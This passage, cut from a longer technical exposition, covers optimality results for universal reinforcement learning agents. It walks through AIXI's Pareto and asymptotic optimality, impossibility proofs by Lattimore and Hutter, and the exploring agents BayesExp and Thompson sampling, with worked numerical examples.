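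Both policies earn the same rewards until the end of h, after which π earns the maximum reward at every step and σ earns none. If they first differ at step 10 and the discount weights are 1/(k(k+1)), the value of π exceeds that of σ by 0.1. So σ does worse than π in at least one environment, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments" because, for any policy proposed as an improvement on π, there is one in which π does better.

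A buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. It also has finitely many states, so the result holds for many classes much smaller than the class of all computable environments. Leike later extended the proof to stochastic policies by rewarding an action that π takes with a higher probability than σ does.

A policy that repeats one action forever is therefore Pareto optimal. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is still true, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

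Balanced Pareto optimality does distinguish between policies, but only relative to the prior that supplies the weights. This distinction can mean little, because for any computable policy there is a dogmatic prior under which that policy comes very close to the highest average. The Legg–Hutter score depends on the prior in the same way. Since the self-optimizing theorem doesn't cover AIXI and Orseau's theorem rules out asymptotic optimality, Leike and Hutter concluded that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". Hutter had written in his 2005 book that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but Leike wrote in his thesis that these results seriously challenge that claim.

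### Could a natural choice of machine exclude bad priors?

The universal Turing machines behind the dogmatic and indifference priors are contrived, and a natural machine might give AIXI a sensible prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural machine without simply listing the ones that cause trouble.

A compiler is code that lets one machine run programs written for another. An obvious test might count a machine as natural if short compilers connect it with some standard reference machine. For the dogmatic prior, Leike and Hutter calculate that running ordinary programs on the bad machine takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 4 bits when ε = 1/9.

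Such a change does little harm to a predictor, because four more bits of complexity raise Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error by only about 1.4. But the same change can determine whether AIXI ever tries a second lever.

The compiler in the other direction must contain a description of the policy π. A limit on the compiler's length would exclude dogmas about complicated policies, but not necessarily one about "always pull the left lever", which takes very few bits to describe. The test also presupposes a reference machine, so someone must still choose one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine by looking for a stable distribution over universal machines, based on how likely they are to simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

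Designers could choose a prior that suits their purpose instead of seeking a uniquely correct one. In *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggests that even without a correct prior there may be a "right prior for me" that designers could extract and build into an agent. This is a reasonable way to avoid a particular dogma, since a designer who sees no reason to expect punishment for pulling the right lever can give little weight to a world where that happens. But simplicity alone would no longer determine the prior, and Orseau's theorem would still apply, since it holds for both natural and unnatural priors.

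### Is Bayes-optimality the right standard?

Another reply is that the theorems are correct but don't reveal a defect. Orseau himself took this view in the abstract of *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, calling AIXI's behaviour suboptimal "in a certain sense" but "still the most rational one".

The earlier example with a starting step for each k supports him. After the failed search at step 10, another search has at most a 0.1% chance of doubling the agent's reward, and otherwise the agent loses nearly all the reward within its horizon. If the agent's prior is a good summary of what it knows, an agent that searches anyway will on average earn less than AIXI. To be asymptotically optimal, it must make such searches infinitely often in every environment, for the sake of the few in which they succeed. The case for stopping is even stronger when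 a search might also lead into a trap.

This defence works as long as the prior deserves the agent's trust, and the dogmatic prior puts that in doubt. An agent with a dogmatic prior is just as Bayes-optimal under its own prior as one that explores sensibly. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter's paper on exploration and traps, a reader asks why the paper doesn't recommend Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality. The reply is that one can say little about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn, because that depends entirely on the prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior.

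The disagreement therefore depends on the source of the prior's probabilities. If the probability of 0.001 reflects evidence about how often such opportunities arise, the agent is right to stop searching. In AIXI, it reflects the length of programs on a machine that someone chose, and choosing a different machine could make it 0.6. Bayes-optimality defines how an agent should act given its beliefs, but it gives a designer no way to choose between two universal priors. Asymptotic optimality does give the designer a criterion that is independent of the prior, but it requires exploration that the agent itself expects not to be worthwhile.

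### Adding exploration

The most direct remedy is to keep the Bayesian learner but make it explore more than its expected reward justifies. Several agents do this, and under suitable discounting they meet some of the weaker definitions of asymptotic optimality for every positive prior. This addresses both objections to AIXI, because an agent that keeps testing alternatives will eventually test its dogmatic beliefs too.

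However, the resulting agent is no longer AIXI and lacks the one optimality property that AIXI has by definition. Leike and Hutter also object that the extra exploration is excessive because it includes actions that, by the agent's own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

The agent also can't explore first and then switch permanently to AIXI's policy. Leike considers a policy that seeks information until some step t and maximises expected reward afterwards. The switch would be safe if t came late enough for the Bayesian policy to be nearly optimal. But to check this, the agent would have to compare the Bayesian policy's value with the optimal value in the true environment, and it doesn't know which environment that is.

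### AIXI's standing in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still treats AIXI as the theoretical ideal. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, place "Universal AI" at the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence and call it theoretically well understood. This view is compatible with Orseau's theorem, because an agent can have the highest average value under its prior and still get only half the available reward forever in some environments.

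In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on AIXI but object to a different feature, its separation from the world it acts in. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they treat themselves as part of the universe they are learning about. If the true universe has positive weight in the prior, the agents' predictions converge to the truth. When several agents interact, their behaviour then approaches an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs.

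AIXI's decision to stay forever in Orseau's environment is also a best response to its own beliefs, so an equilibrium of this kind does not by itself guarantee enough exploration. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their idealised agents could set a "gold standard" for multi-agent learning. In 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* allowed that AIXI might still serve as a "gold standard" for AI, but only as a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine.

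## Which guarantees can no agent satisfy?

Orseau's theorem is about Bayes-optimal agents. Its proof depends on how such an agent weighs a search against the reward it would give up, so an agent that explores for some other reason might do better. Lattimore and Hutter examined in 2011 how much better any agent could do. For the class of all deterministic computable environments, they proved three limits:

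1. If the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. If the discount weights are 1/(k(k+1)), no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, whether or not a program can compute it.

"Policy" here always means a deterministic policy. An agent has to succeed in every environment in its class, so these limits also hold for any larger class, such as one that adds environments with random elements. They also hold if the agent can choose among countably infinitely many actions.

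### One history, two environments

The proofs for strong optimality and for the weights 1/(k(k+1)) follow the same plan. Suppose that a policy π succeeds in a simple environment μ. Success restricts what π can do there, because an agent that keeps returning to bad actions doesn't earn the best available reward. The proof then constructs an environment ν that gives the same rewards as μ to any agent that obeys those restrictions, and eventually gives higher rewards to an agent that breaks them. Since π receives the same rewards in both environments, it takes the same actions in both, and these actions are suboptimal in ν.

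Orseau's proof about staying and searching has the same structure, but in that proof AIXI stops searching because of its estimates. Here the definition of success rules out the exploration, so the argument holds whatever the agent believes and however it reasons. It also applies to policies that no program could compute.

The argument requires π to be deterministic. In a deterministic environment, such a policy produces exactly one infinite history. The policy and environment therefore determine, before the first step, whether π ever tries a particular action after step 1,000, and the construction of ν uses that answer.

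### Why strong optimality fails

Let μ be an environment with two actions, up and down, and no observations. Up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0, so the best policy always chooses up and has value 1/2. If the policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal, its value in μ must approach 1/2.

This limits how long π can keep choosing down. A run of consecutive downs is *long* if its steps carry more than a quarter of the discount weight remaining when it starts. With geometric discounting at 0.9, three steps are enough, because they carry 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271 of that weight. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), a long run must last more than a third of the agent's age at its start, so it needs at least 101 steps if it starts at step 300 and 1,001 if it starts at step 3,000.

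When π starts a long run, it earns nothing on more than a quarter of the remaining weight and at most 1/2 on the rest. Its value is therefore below 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8, and the gap is more than 1/8. If π started long runs infinitely often, the gap would exceed 1/8 infinitely often and could not go to zero. So there is a step T from which π never starts another long run.

The environment ν is identical to μ, with reward 1/2 for up and 0 for down, until the agent completes a long run of downs that started at step T or later. From the last step of that run onward, down always gives reward 1. Since π never completes such a run, it receives the same rewards as in μ, and its value is at most 1/2.

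Compare an agent that switches to down at some step t after T and never goes back. It earns nothing until the last step of its first long run. The steps before that carry at most a quarter of the remaining weight, since otherwise the run would already have been long enough. The agent earns full reward on the other three quarters, so

V⋆(ν, h) − V(π, ν, h) ≥ 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4

at every step from T onwards. With geometric discounting at 0.9, the two unpaid steps use up only 0.19 of the weight, and the gap is at least 0.31.

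The reward in ν depends on a run of downs because a single down may barely lower the value. Under geometric discounting at 0.9, each down lowers the value by 0.05 at the step where π takes it, so a strongly optimal π must eventually stop choosing down. ν could then give reward 1 for every down after some step, and the gap would be 1/2. But under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), one down at step t lowers the value by only 1/(2(t+1)), so an agent could keep trying down occasionally forever and still approach the optimum. A run that carries a quarter of the weight, however, lowers the value by at least 1/8 under any discounting.

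Leike shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon. This requirement conflicts with strong optimality. A deterministic agent that explores this much in environment μ keeps falling short of the optimum, and one that stops exploring will miss the reward in some environment ν.

The proof requires an infinite class, consisting of μ and one version of ν for each possible T. If the class contained only the versions with T up to 1,000, an agent could make one long run after step 1,000, see whether down begins to give reward, and then act optimally forever. But T has no upper limit, so every test leaves later values of T unchecked. The argument does not depend on traps. An agent in ν can start the required run at any time, and the run never uses up much more than a quarter of the remaining weight unless a single step does.

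As in Orseau's proof, the altered environment is computable because its program only has to store the number T and calculate how long a run must be. That calculation requires a computable discount function. Lattimore and Hutter think strong optimality is probably possible under some incomputable discount functions, but they expect these to be pathological. All the well-known discount functions are computable, although Hutter has suggested the incomputable weights γₜ = 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵗ⁾, where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs t.

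### Does allowing a small permanent loss help?

Kim and Lee cite the theorem as showing that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for any ε below 1/4. The original proof alone covers a smaller range of ε. An agent that is allowed to lose 0.2 forever can keep making long runs in μ, because the loss from each run can be little more than 1/8. If it does, it will find the better reward in ν.

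The proof works unchanged for ε below 1/8. It extends to every ε below 1/6 if a long run is defined as one that carries more than a third of the remaining weight. The agent then loses more than 1/6 in μ on each long run, and an agent that gives up such runs loses at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 in ν. Extending the proof to 1/4 would require a further argument. In any case, a deterministic agent cannot achieve an arbitrarily small tolerance.

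Deterministic agents cannot achieve asymptotic optimality in mean either, because in deterministic environments it requires the same of them as strong asymptotic optimality, as Leike notes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that a random policy can instead explore with probability 1/t at step t, so that the probability goes to zero but the agent still explores infinitely often.

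### An environment that runs the agent's program

The up/down argument doesn't rule out weak optimality. With a geometric discount factor of 0.9, an agent could choose down three times in a row starting at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. In μ these runs take up a vanishing share of its time, so its average gap goes to zero, and in ν the agent will discover the better reward during one of them.

A different construction works against every such agent that a program can compute. Suppose a program computes the policy π. The environment runs this program on the history so far, then gives a reward of 0 if the agent takes the action π prescribes and 1 otherwise. The policy π receives 0 at every step, while an agent that always takes a different action receives 1, so the gap between them is 1 at every step and on average.

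For example, an agent might alternate between two levers for 100 steps, starting with the left, and then always pull the lever with the higher average reward, choosing the left if they are tied. The environment built from this policy places a reward of 1 on the lever the agent doesn't pull at each step, which is the right lever at step 1, the left at step 2, and so on. After 100 steps both averages are 0, so the agent pulls the left lever forever, while the right lever would give a reward of 1 at every step.

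A more sophisticated program that detects its constant losses and varies its choices would still lose, because it would base those choices on the history, and the environment can make the same calculation from the same history. Even if the agent works out what the environment is doing, its program must still output some action, and that action will earn no reward.

This proof is simpler than the other two. It needs only one environment and places no condition on the discount function. Its gap of 1 means that a computable deterministic policy fails under every definition of asymptotic optimality, including the ε-version for every ε below 1. Lattimore and Hutter say the idea is not really new and credit Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an elegant universal theory of prediction?* The same method defeats any computable predictor, using a source that always emits the bit the predictor considers less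 likely.

The environment's program consists of the policy's program and a few extra instructions, so the two are about equally complex. An agent with a 1,000-bit program fails in an environment whose simplicity weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Such an environment would have almost no effect on an average weighted by simplicity, but asymptotic optimality requires success there too. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the world is generally adversarial in this way. They see a possible problem when the environment is also a learning agent, because each side could then gain by becoming more complex than the other, without limit.

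The proof doesn't cover incomputable policies. If no program can compute π, no program can compute an environment built from it in this way, so the environment falls outside the class. The proof also doesn't cover programs that use random bits, because the environment can't calculate their choices in advance.

### When the horizon grows with the agent's age

Under some discount functions, no policy can be weakly optimal, even an incomputable one. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for the weights γₖ = 1/(k(k+1)), where half of the weight remaining at step t falls within the next t steps.

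The actions are again up and down. In μ, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/2 − ε. The final choice of ε is 1/4, so down gives 1/4. The relevant runs now last from some step t to step 2t.

Suppose π chooses down at every step from 1,000 to 2,000. At step 1,000, this run carries about half of the remaining weight, and down gives 1/4 less reward than up, so the gap is about 1/8. By step 1,500, the rest of the run carries a quarter of the remaining weight, and the gap is about 1/16. So the gap is at least 1/16 for about 500 of the first 2,000 steps, and the average gap over all 2,000 is at least about 1/64. The true average is higher, because this estimate leaves out the second half of the run and the steps before it, when the approaching run already lowers the agent's value. If π chooses up before step 1,000 and after step 2,000, the average is close to 1/16.

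The calculation gives the same result for a run from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000. If π made such runs infinitely often, its average gap would rise back to at least 1/64 after each one, however far apart they were. A weakly optimal π must therefore stop making them after some step T.

ν gives the same rewards as μ until the agent completes a run from some step t ≥ T to step 2t. After that, down always gives a reward of 1. Since π never completes such a run, its value never exceeds 1/2. (The paper's definition of ν appears to swap the rewards for up and down before the run is complete. The rewards given here are the ones the paper's calculation uses.)

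An agent that chooses down forever from step t earns 1/4 on half of the remaining weight and 1 on the other half. Its value is

1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 1 = 5/8,

apart from a correction for the last step of the run, which goes to zero as t grows. The gap is therefore at least 5/8 − 1/2 = 1/8 in the limit, and so is the average gap. This contradicts the assumption that π is weakly optimal in every environment of the class.

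For a general ε, the limit of this gap is 1/4 − ε/2, so any ε strictly between 0 and 1/2 would work. With ε = 0, runs of down would not reduce the reward in μ, so π would not need to stop making them. With ε = 1/2, down would give no reward until the run was complete, and the full reward afterwards would only just make up for the loss, so the agent would get the same 1/2 that it could get from up.

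The growing horizon makes exploration take too much of the agent's time, because the length of a useful experiment grows in proportion to the agent's age. At step t, half of the weight still lies beyond step 2t, so a reward that starts after step 2t is well worth having. But to rule out such rewards, the agent has to experiment for as long as it has lived so far, and by the end the experiment has taken up half of its life.

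Making experiments rarer reduces the share of time an agent explores under geometric discounting, but not under the weights 1/(k(k+1)). With a discount factor of 0.9, the next seven steps always carry more than half of the remaining weight. An agent that explores for seven steps at a time, starting at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, explores for at most 140 of its first million steps, or 0.014%. Under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), even if an agent waited until step 1,000,000 to start its first experiment, the experiment would have to last until step 2,000,000 to cover more than half of the remaining weight.

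### What an existence proof must avoid

Each proof covers certain policies and discount functions, and requires the class to contain certain environments.

| Guarantee ruled out | Policies covered | Discounting | Environments the class must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimality | Deterministic, computable or not | Any computable discount function | μ, and ν for arbitrarily large T |
| Weak optimality of computable policies | Deterministic and computable | Any | For each such policy, the environment that pays for every other action |
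| Weak optimality under a growing horizon | Deterministic, computable or not | γₖ = 1/(k(k+1)) | μ, and ν for arbitrarily large T |

Any proof that a strongly optimal agent exists for all computable environments under an ordinary discount function must therefore let the agent act at random. A deterministic agent can be weakly optimal, but only if no program can compute it and its discount function has a horizon that doesn't grow as fast as the agent's age. Lattimore and Hutter constructed such an agent for geometric discounting.

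One could also choose a smaller class, but for strong optimality it would have to leave out some very simple environments. Under geometric discounting at 0.9, ν only has to count to T, track up to three consecutive downs, and record whether a long run has occurred. It is a deterministic machine with finitely many states, and π fails in it only because π can't observe ν's current state. A class that excludes ν must therefore limit how much of an environment's state can be hidden from the agent, or how late the environment can change.

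Environments that run the agent's program are easier to exclude. If an agent's choices depend on its whole history, the environment built from it generally needs unlimited memory, so it is not a finite-state Markov decision process. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that a computable agent might be weakly optimal in some extremely large class that excludes such environments.

An agent that avoids all these obstacles must still explore for long enough at a time. Lattimore and Hutter note that their own agent needs bursts of consecutive exploratory steps, since it would fail in environments like those in the proof for growing horizons if it explored one step at a time. Even under geometric discounting, no fixed burst length is enough. Suppose up gives a reward of 0.01, and down gives nothing for 20 steps in a row and then 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps choosing it. With a discount factor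 of 0.9, choosing down forever is worth 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. An agent that never explores for more than ten steps at a time would miss this, and the smaller the reward for up, the longer an experiment can be and still be worthwhile. The bursts must therefore keep getting longer, while taking up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

### Which discount functions allow weak optimality?

The 2011 theorems settled two cases, geometric discounting and the weights 1/(k(k+1)). Lattimore and Hutter expected the negative result to extend to every computable discount function whose horizon exceeds some fixed multiple of the agent's age infinitely often, and the positive result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of age. These conjectures didn't cover a wide range of horizons, including those that grow with the square root of age, and they listed a complete classification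 as an open problem.

Lattimore's thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, settled most of this range with two theorems, which Leike restates. Lattimore deliberately ignores how much computation an agent needs. Let Hₜ(ε) be the effective horizon at step t. If Hₜ(ε)/t does not go to zero for some ε > 0, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. If the horizon never shrinks as t increases and the ratio goes to zero for every ε > 0, an agent called BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal. BayesExp combines Bayesian planning with periods of exploration, and it also succeeds in stochastic environments.

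The boundary therefore lies at horizons that grow in proportion to the agent's age. The following examples show how much discount functions can differ in how fast their horizons grow with age.

| Weights γₖ | Steps that carry half of the remaining weight at step 1,000,000 | Can a deterministic policy be weakly optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9ᵏ | 7 | Yes |
| exp(−√k)/√k | About 1,400 | Yes |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 1,000,000 | No |
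| 1/(k · ln²(k+1)) | About 1,000,000,000,000 | No |

With the weights exp(−√k)/√k, the horizon grows without limit, but experiments can still be rare enough. If an agent starts an experiment at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and runs each until half of the remaining weight has passed, the experiments take up about 0.3% of its first million steps, and this share keeps falling. With the weights 1/(k · ln²(k+1)), an agent at step t has to look ahead to about step t² to cover half of the remaining weight, so one experiment of this length would take up nearly all of the agent's life by the time it ended.

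A deterministic agent whose patience grows in proportion to its age cannot be guaranteed to approach optimal performance, even on average. This casts some doubt on the idea that more patience makes an agent better. Lattimore and Hutter called it surprising that an agent may be unable to explore enough to learn its environment while still meeting this weak requirement of optimal performance on average.

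Legg and Hutter had proposed avoiding a discount function by considering only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so that an agent can maximise the plain sum. All the impossibility results still hold in that setting, but the proof that a weakly optimal agent exists no longer works. One therefore has to choose a discount function, and Lattimore and Hutter regard that choice as a major philosophical problem.

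The classification has gaps even for deterministic policies. The theorem about BayesExp doesn't cover horizons that stay small relative to the agent's age but sometimes shrink. The impossibility proofs don't cover incomputable discount functions, for which the altered environments may also be incomputable.

Much less is settled for random policies. Leike stresses that the negative theorems apply only to deterministic policies, and proves that Thompson sampling, an agent based on random sampling, is asymptotically optimal in mean under any discount function, including one with weights 1/(k(k+1)). In 2016, Leike left open whether this agent is also weakly optimal.

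## Which agents become optimal on average or in expectation?

The impossibility theorems still allow a deterministic agent to be weakly optimal if no program can compute it and its horizon grows more slowly than its age, and none of their three proofs apply to agents that randomize their actions. Three agents published between 2011 and 2016 fall into these two categories. Each mostly acts on its current beliefs but has a rule that makes it keep testing them. The rules differ greatly between agents, as do the proofs of optimality.

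### Bursts of random actions

Lattimore and Hutter built the first of these agents for deterministic computable environments and geometric discounting. The agent has a list of all such environments. At each step, it normally takes the action that is optimal in the first environment on the list that fits the whole history. But at step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of about log n steps in which it picks every action by flipping a coin. With natural logarithms, a burst lasts about 7 steps at step 1,000 and 14 at step 1,000,000.

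The agent changes its model only finitely many times. Once an observation contradicts an environment, no later observation can make it fit again. The true environment μ always fits, so the agent never moves past it on the list. If μ is number 1,000, the agent changes its model at most 999 times. The final model ν may still differ from μ, because it only has to fit what the agent sees.

The next step in the proof is to show that ν is good enough to plan with. Suppose instead that ν's optimal policy falls short in μ by some fixed amount on "bad" steps, whose share of all steps does not go to zero. If a tenth of the first million steps are bad, each of those 100,000 steps starts a burst with probability at least one in a million, so the expected number of bursts at bad steps is at least 0.1. The same calculation applies at ever larger scales, so the expected number of such bursts is infinite,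 and with probability 1 infinitely many occur.

At a bad step, μ and ν must differ within one effective horizon, either along the actions that are optimal in μ or along those that are optimal in ν. If they matched along both, the plan that is optimal in ν would do about as well in μ as the best plan does. (Lattimore and Hutter's lemma covers only the first case. The second arises when ν predicts rewards that μ does not give.) A burst that happens to take the actions along which they differ therefore contradicts ν. If the horizon is h steps, coin flips produce a given sequence of h actions with probability 2⁻ʰ. This probability is the same for every burst, so with probability 1 at least one of infinitely many bursts takes the required actions. That outcome contradicts the assumption that ν was the final model.

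This step requires bursts of at least h steps, and h grows as the loss to be detected shrinks. Since log n grows without limit, the bursts eventually become long enough for any h. With a discount factor of 0.9, detecting losses of about 0.01 takes 44 steps, and bursts don't get that long until around step 10¹⁹.

The share of time the agent spends exploring still tends to zero. The expected number of exploratory steps up to step n is about (log n)²/2, or roughly 100 in the first million steps and 200 in the first billion. An approaching burst also lowers the agent's value for up to an effective horizon beforehand, but the first million steps contain only about 14 bursts, so this affects at most a few hundred more steps. Outside these stretches the agent follows ν's optimal policy, which does well on average, so the agent is weakly optimal.

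Lattimore and Hutter can also remove the randomness by replacing the agent's coin flips with one fixed sequence that passes every computable test for randomness. The resulting policy is deterministic, but no program can compute it, as their impossibility theorem requires.

Random bursts are a very slow way to search. In the earlier example, up gives a reward of 0.01, while down gives nothing for 20 steps and then 1 per step. If the agent had to find the better reward through coin flips, the expected number of successful bursts would reach 1 only at a step whose number has more than 1,000 digits.

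Cohen and colleagues point out that exploring at a rate of 1/t can miss features of an environment that become visible at exponentially rarer times, so the agent may never find them. Suppose up always gives a reward of 1/2, while down gives 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at all other steps. The chance that any exploration burst after step 1,000 covers one of those rewarding steps is below 2%, so the agent may go on choosing up at all of them. It remains weakly optimal because these steps make up a vanishing share of all steps.

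The method also requires deterministic environments. If one environment gives a reward with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.6, no finite history contradicts either, so an agent that keeps the first model that fits would never switch to the other. Lattimore and Hutter expected an extension to stochastic environments to be possible but messy. They also expected AIXI to become weakly optimal if it were given a similar exploration component.

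### Exploring while there is something to learn

BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013 and Leike later revised, carries out much of that plan. It keeps AIXI's method of planning for reward but replaces random bursts with directed ones. The measure it uses is information gain. If the agent has the history h and then sees a further stretch of history h′, the gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its new beliefs to its old ones:

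IG(h′ | h) = Σ w(ν | hh′) · log₂(w(ν | hh′) / w(ν | h)).

In the earlier example, the lever pays with probability 2/3 in one environment and 1/3 in the other. A first payment changes the agent's beliefs from 1/2 and 1/2 to 2/3 and 1/3, an information gain of about 0.08 bits. If the lever always paid in one environment and never in the other, a single pull would identify the environment, a gain of one bit.

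Surprise would be a worse guide than information gain because, as Leike notes, an agent seeking unpredictable observations gets distracted by noise. A screen that shows a fair coin toss at every step is always surprising, but if every environment in the class predicts fair tosses, the agent gains no information by watching it.

BayesExp uses a sequence of thresholds ε₁, ε₂, … that falls towards zero. At step t it calculates how much information the most informative policy is expected to gain over one effective horizon. If this gain exceeds εₜ, the agent follows that policy for the entire horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action and checks again. *AIXIjs* describes the agent as tracking two value functions, one for reward and one for information.

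When BayesExp is not exploring, it has good forecasts for every policy, including those it has never tried. This follows from an identity that Cohen and colleagues also use for their agent. A policy's expected information gain equals the average divergence between each environment's predictions for that policy and the mixture's predictions, weighted by the posterior. If no policy has an expected gain above εₜ, the true environment's term in this average is also at most εₜ. Its predictions therefore diverge from the mixture's by at most εₜ divided by its posterior weight, which stays above some positive level with probability 1.

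Suppose the posterior weight of the truth is 0.1 and the threshold has fallen to 0.00003 bits. The divergence is then at most 0.0003 bits for every policy. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the two sets of predictions give any event differ by at most about 0.01, so the agent's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most about 0.01. The policy it estimates to be best is therefore at most about 0.02 worse than the true best. AIXI's estimates have no such guarantee for actions it never takes.

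### Why the prior needs finite entropy

The other half of the proof limits how often BayesExp explores. The entropy of the agent's beliefs,

Σ w(ν) · log₂(1/w(ν)),

measures how uncertain it is about its environment. Expected information gain is the expected fall in this entropy. Since entropy cannot drop below zero, an agent whose prior has an entropy of 10 bits can expect to gain at most 10 bits over its whole life. Each exploration phase that starts by step t has an expected gain of more than εₜ, so the agent expects at most 10/εₜ such phases.

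Suppose the threshold at step t is t^(−1/3) bits and the discount factor is 0.9. At step 1,000,000, the threshold is 0.01 bits and the effective horizon is 44 steps. The agent expects at most 1,000 exploration phases by then, taking at most 44,000 steps, or 4.4% of all steps so far. By step 1,000,000,000, it expects at most 10,000 phases of up to 66 steps each, or less than 0.07% of all steps so far.

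These limits are expectations under the agent's own prior. The prior gives the true environment μ some positive weight w(μ), however small, so the expected number of phases in μ is at most 1/w(μ) times the expected number under the prior. The expected gains of all the phases also sum to a finite total with probability 1, so the share of time spent exploring goes to zero on almost every history, as weak optimality requires.

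Some priors have infinite entropy. If environment k has weight 2⁻ᵏ, the entropy is 2 bits, but if the weights fall as slowly as 1/(k · ln² k), their sum is finite and the entropy is infinite. Hutter's simplicity weights 2⁻ᴷ also have infinite entropy, so the argument does not limit exploration when they are used. Cohen and colleagues fix this by making the weights fall slightly faster. With weights proportional to 2^(−1.1K), for example, the entropy is finite, every computable environment keeps a positive weight, and the weight of a 20-bit environment shrinks only by a factor of 4 before rescaling.

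The horizon enters because every phase lasts for an entire one. The share of time that goes into exploration by step t is at most a constant times

Hₜ(εₜ) / (εₜ · t),

and Leike's version of the theorem assumes that this ratio goes to zero and that the horizon never shrinks with age. If the horizon grows more slowly than t for every fixed ε, one can always choose thresholds that fall slowly enough. With a horizon proportional to age, no choice of thresholds makes the ratio go to zero.

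Lower thresholds make the agent's forecasts accurate sooner but allow more exploration. With the thresholds in the example, the level of 0.00003 bits is reached only around step 37 trillion.

### Acting on one guess at a time

The third agent does not calculate the value of information at all. William Thompson proposed its method for bandits in 1933, and Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested it for general environments in 2010, with a convergence proof that assumed a finite class and placed strong conditions on the posterior. Leike and colleagues removed those restrictions in 2016. Their version of Thompson sampling repeats two steps:

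1. Draw an environment ρ at random, with probabilities given by the posterior.
2. Follow the optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon Hₜ(εₜ), where the tolerances εₜ fall towards zero.

AIXI plans for the average of all environments, whereas Thompson sampling picks one at random and acts as if it were the true one. They therefore treat unlikely opportunities differently. In the earlier example of staying and searching, a failed search at step 10 left a probability of about 0.001 that some later search would succeed. AIXI then stops searching permanently. About once in a thousand draws, Thompson sampling picks an environment in which a later search succeeds, and acts on it. In a deterministic class, an environment consistent with the history keeps at least its prior weight, so Thompson sampling will eventually draw it or find evidence against it.

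Leike explains why this should lead to good behaviour by sorting environments into three groups. The first contains environments whose optimal policy is also nearly optimal in the true environment μ, so drawing one does no harm. The second contains environments where the agent would expect more reward than it can get in μ. When the agent acts as if it were in one of these, it receives less reward than expected, and that environment loses weight.

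The third group contains environments in which the best achievable reward is lower than in μ. Following the optimal policy for one of them may reveal nothing, since μ may behave exactly as that environment does under that policy. But μ belongs to the first group and keeps a positive posterior weight, so the agent keeps drawing from the first group too. Those draws bring more reward than is possible in the pessimistic environments, so the pessimistic environments lose weight as well.

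This argument is easy to turn into a proof for deterministic classes. In stochastic classes, a disappointing reward may be due to chance, so Leike and colleagues use a different argument.

### The proof of optimality in mean

The proof measures disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments assign to the same event. It first considers the agent's own policy, under which the mixture's predictions converge to those of the true environment μ, whichever environment that is. The posterior-weighted average distance between the environments and the mixture therefore also goes to zero in expectation. So at a late draw, nearly all of the posterior weight lies on environments that predict almost the same future as μ under the agent's own policy.

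That is not yet enough, because two environments can behave the same way under the agent's policy but differently under the optimal policy for a third environment, and this difference matters if the agent draws the third one. The randomness of the draws helps here. The posterior converges with probability 1, so from some point on, a finite set of environments carries nearly all the weight, and each of them stays above some minimum weight m. The agent therefore has a probability of at least m of drawing any one of them now, and at least m of drawing the same one again next time. The second draw is needed because an effective horizon that starts in the middle of one period extends into the next.

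The agent's own policy therefore follows that environment's optimal policy for an entire horizon with probability at least m². If two environments' predictions differ under that optimal policy, they must differ under the agent's policy by at least m² times as much. For example, if m is 0.1 and the predictions differ by 0.2 under the optimal policy, they must differ by at least 0.002 under the agent's. As the difference under the agent's policy shrinks, the largest possible difference under the optimal policy shrinks in proportion.

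So a typical draw ρ agrees with μ, up to some small number 3β, about the value of both π_μ, the optimal policy for μ, and π_ρ, the optimal policy for ρ. Of this error, 2β comes from the remaining disagreement and β from rewards beyond the horizon. At any late history,

V(π_μ, μ) ≤ V(π_μ, ρ) + 3β ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) + 3β ≤ V(π_ρ, μ) + 6β.

The middle inequality holds because no policy does better in ρ than π_ρ. The agent's policy is therefore within 6β of the optimum in the true environment.

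Leike and colleagues show that all the required conditions hold together with a probability of at least 1 − 6δ. Both δ and β can be as small as one likes if the agent has run long enough. With both at 0.001, the gap is below 0.006 with a probability of at least 0.994, and since the gap never exceeds 1, its expected value is below 0.012. The expected gap therefore goes to zero, which is optimality in mean. The theorem covers every countable class of environments, including stochastic ones, and every positive prior, even those with infinite entropy. It gives no rate of convergence, because m and the time the posterior takes to settle depend on the environment and on chance.

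### What the two Bayesian agents learn

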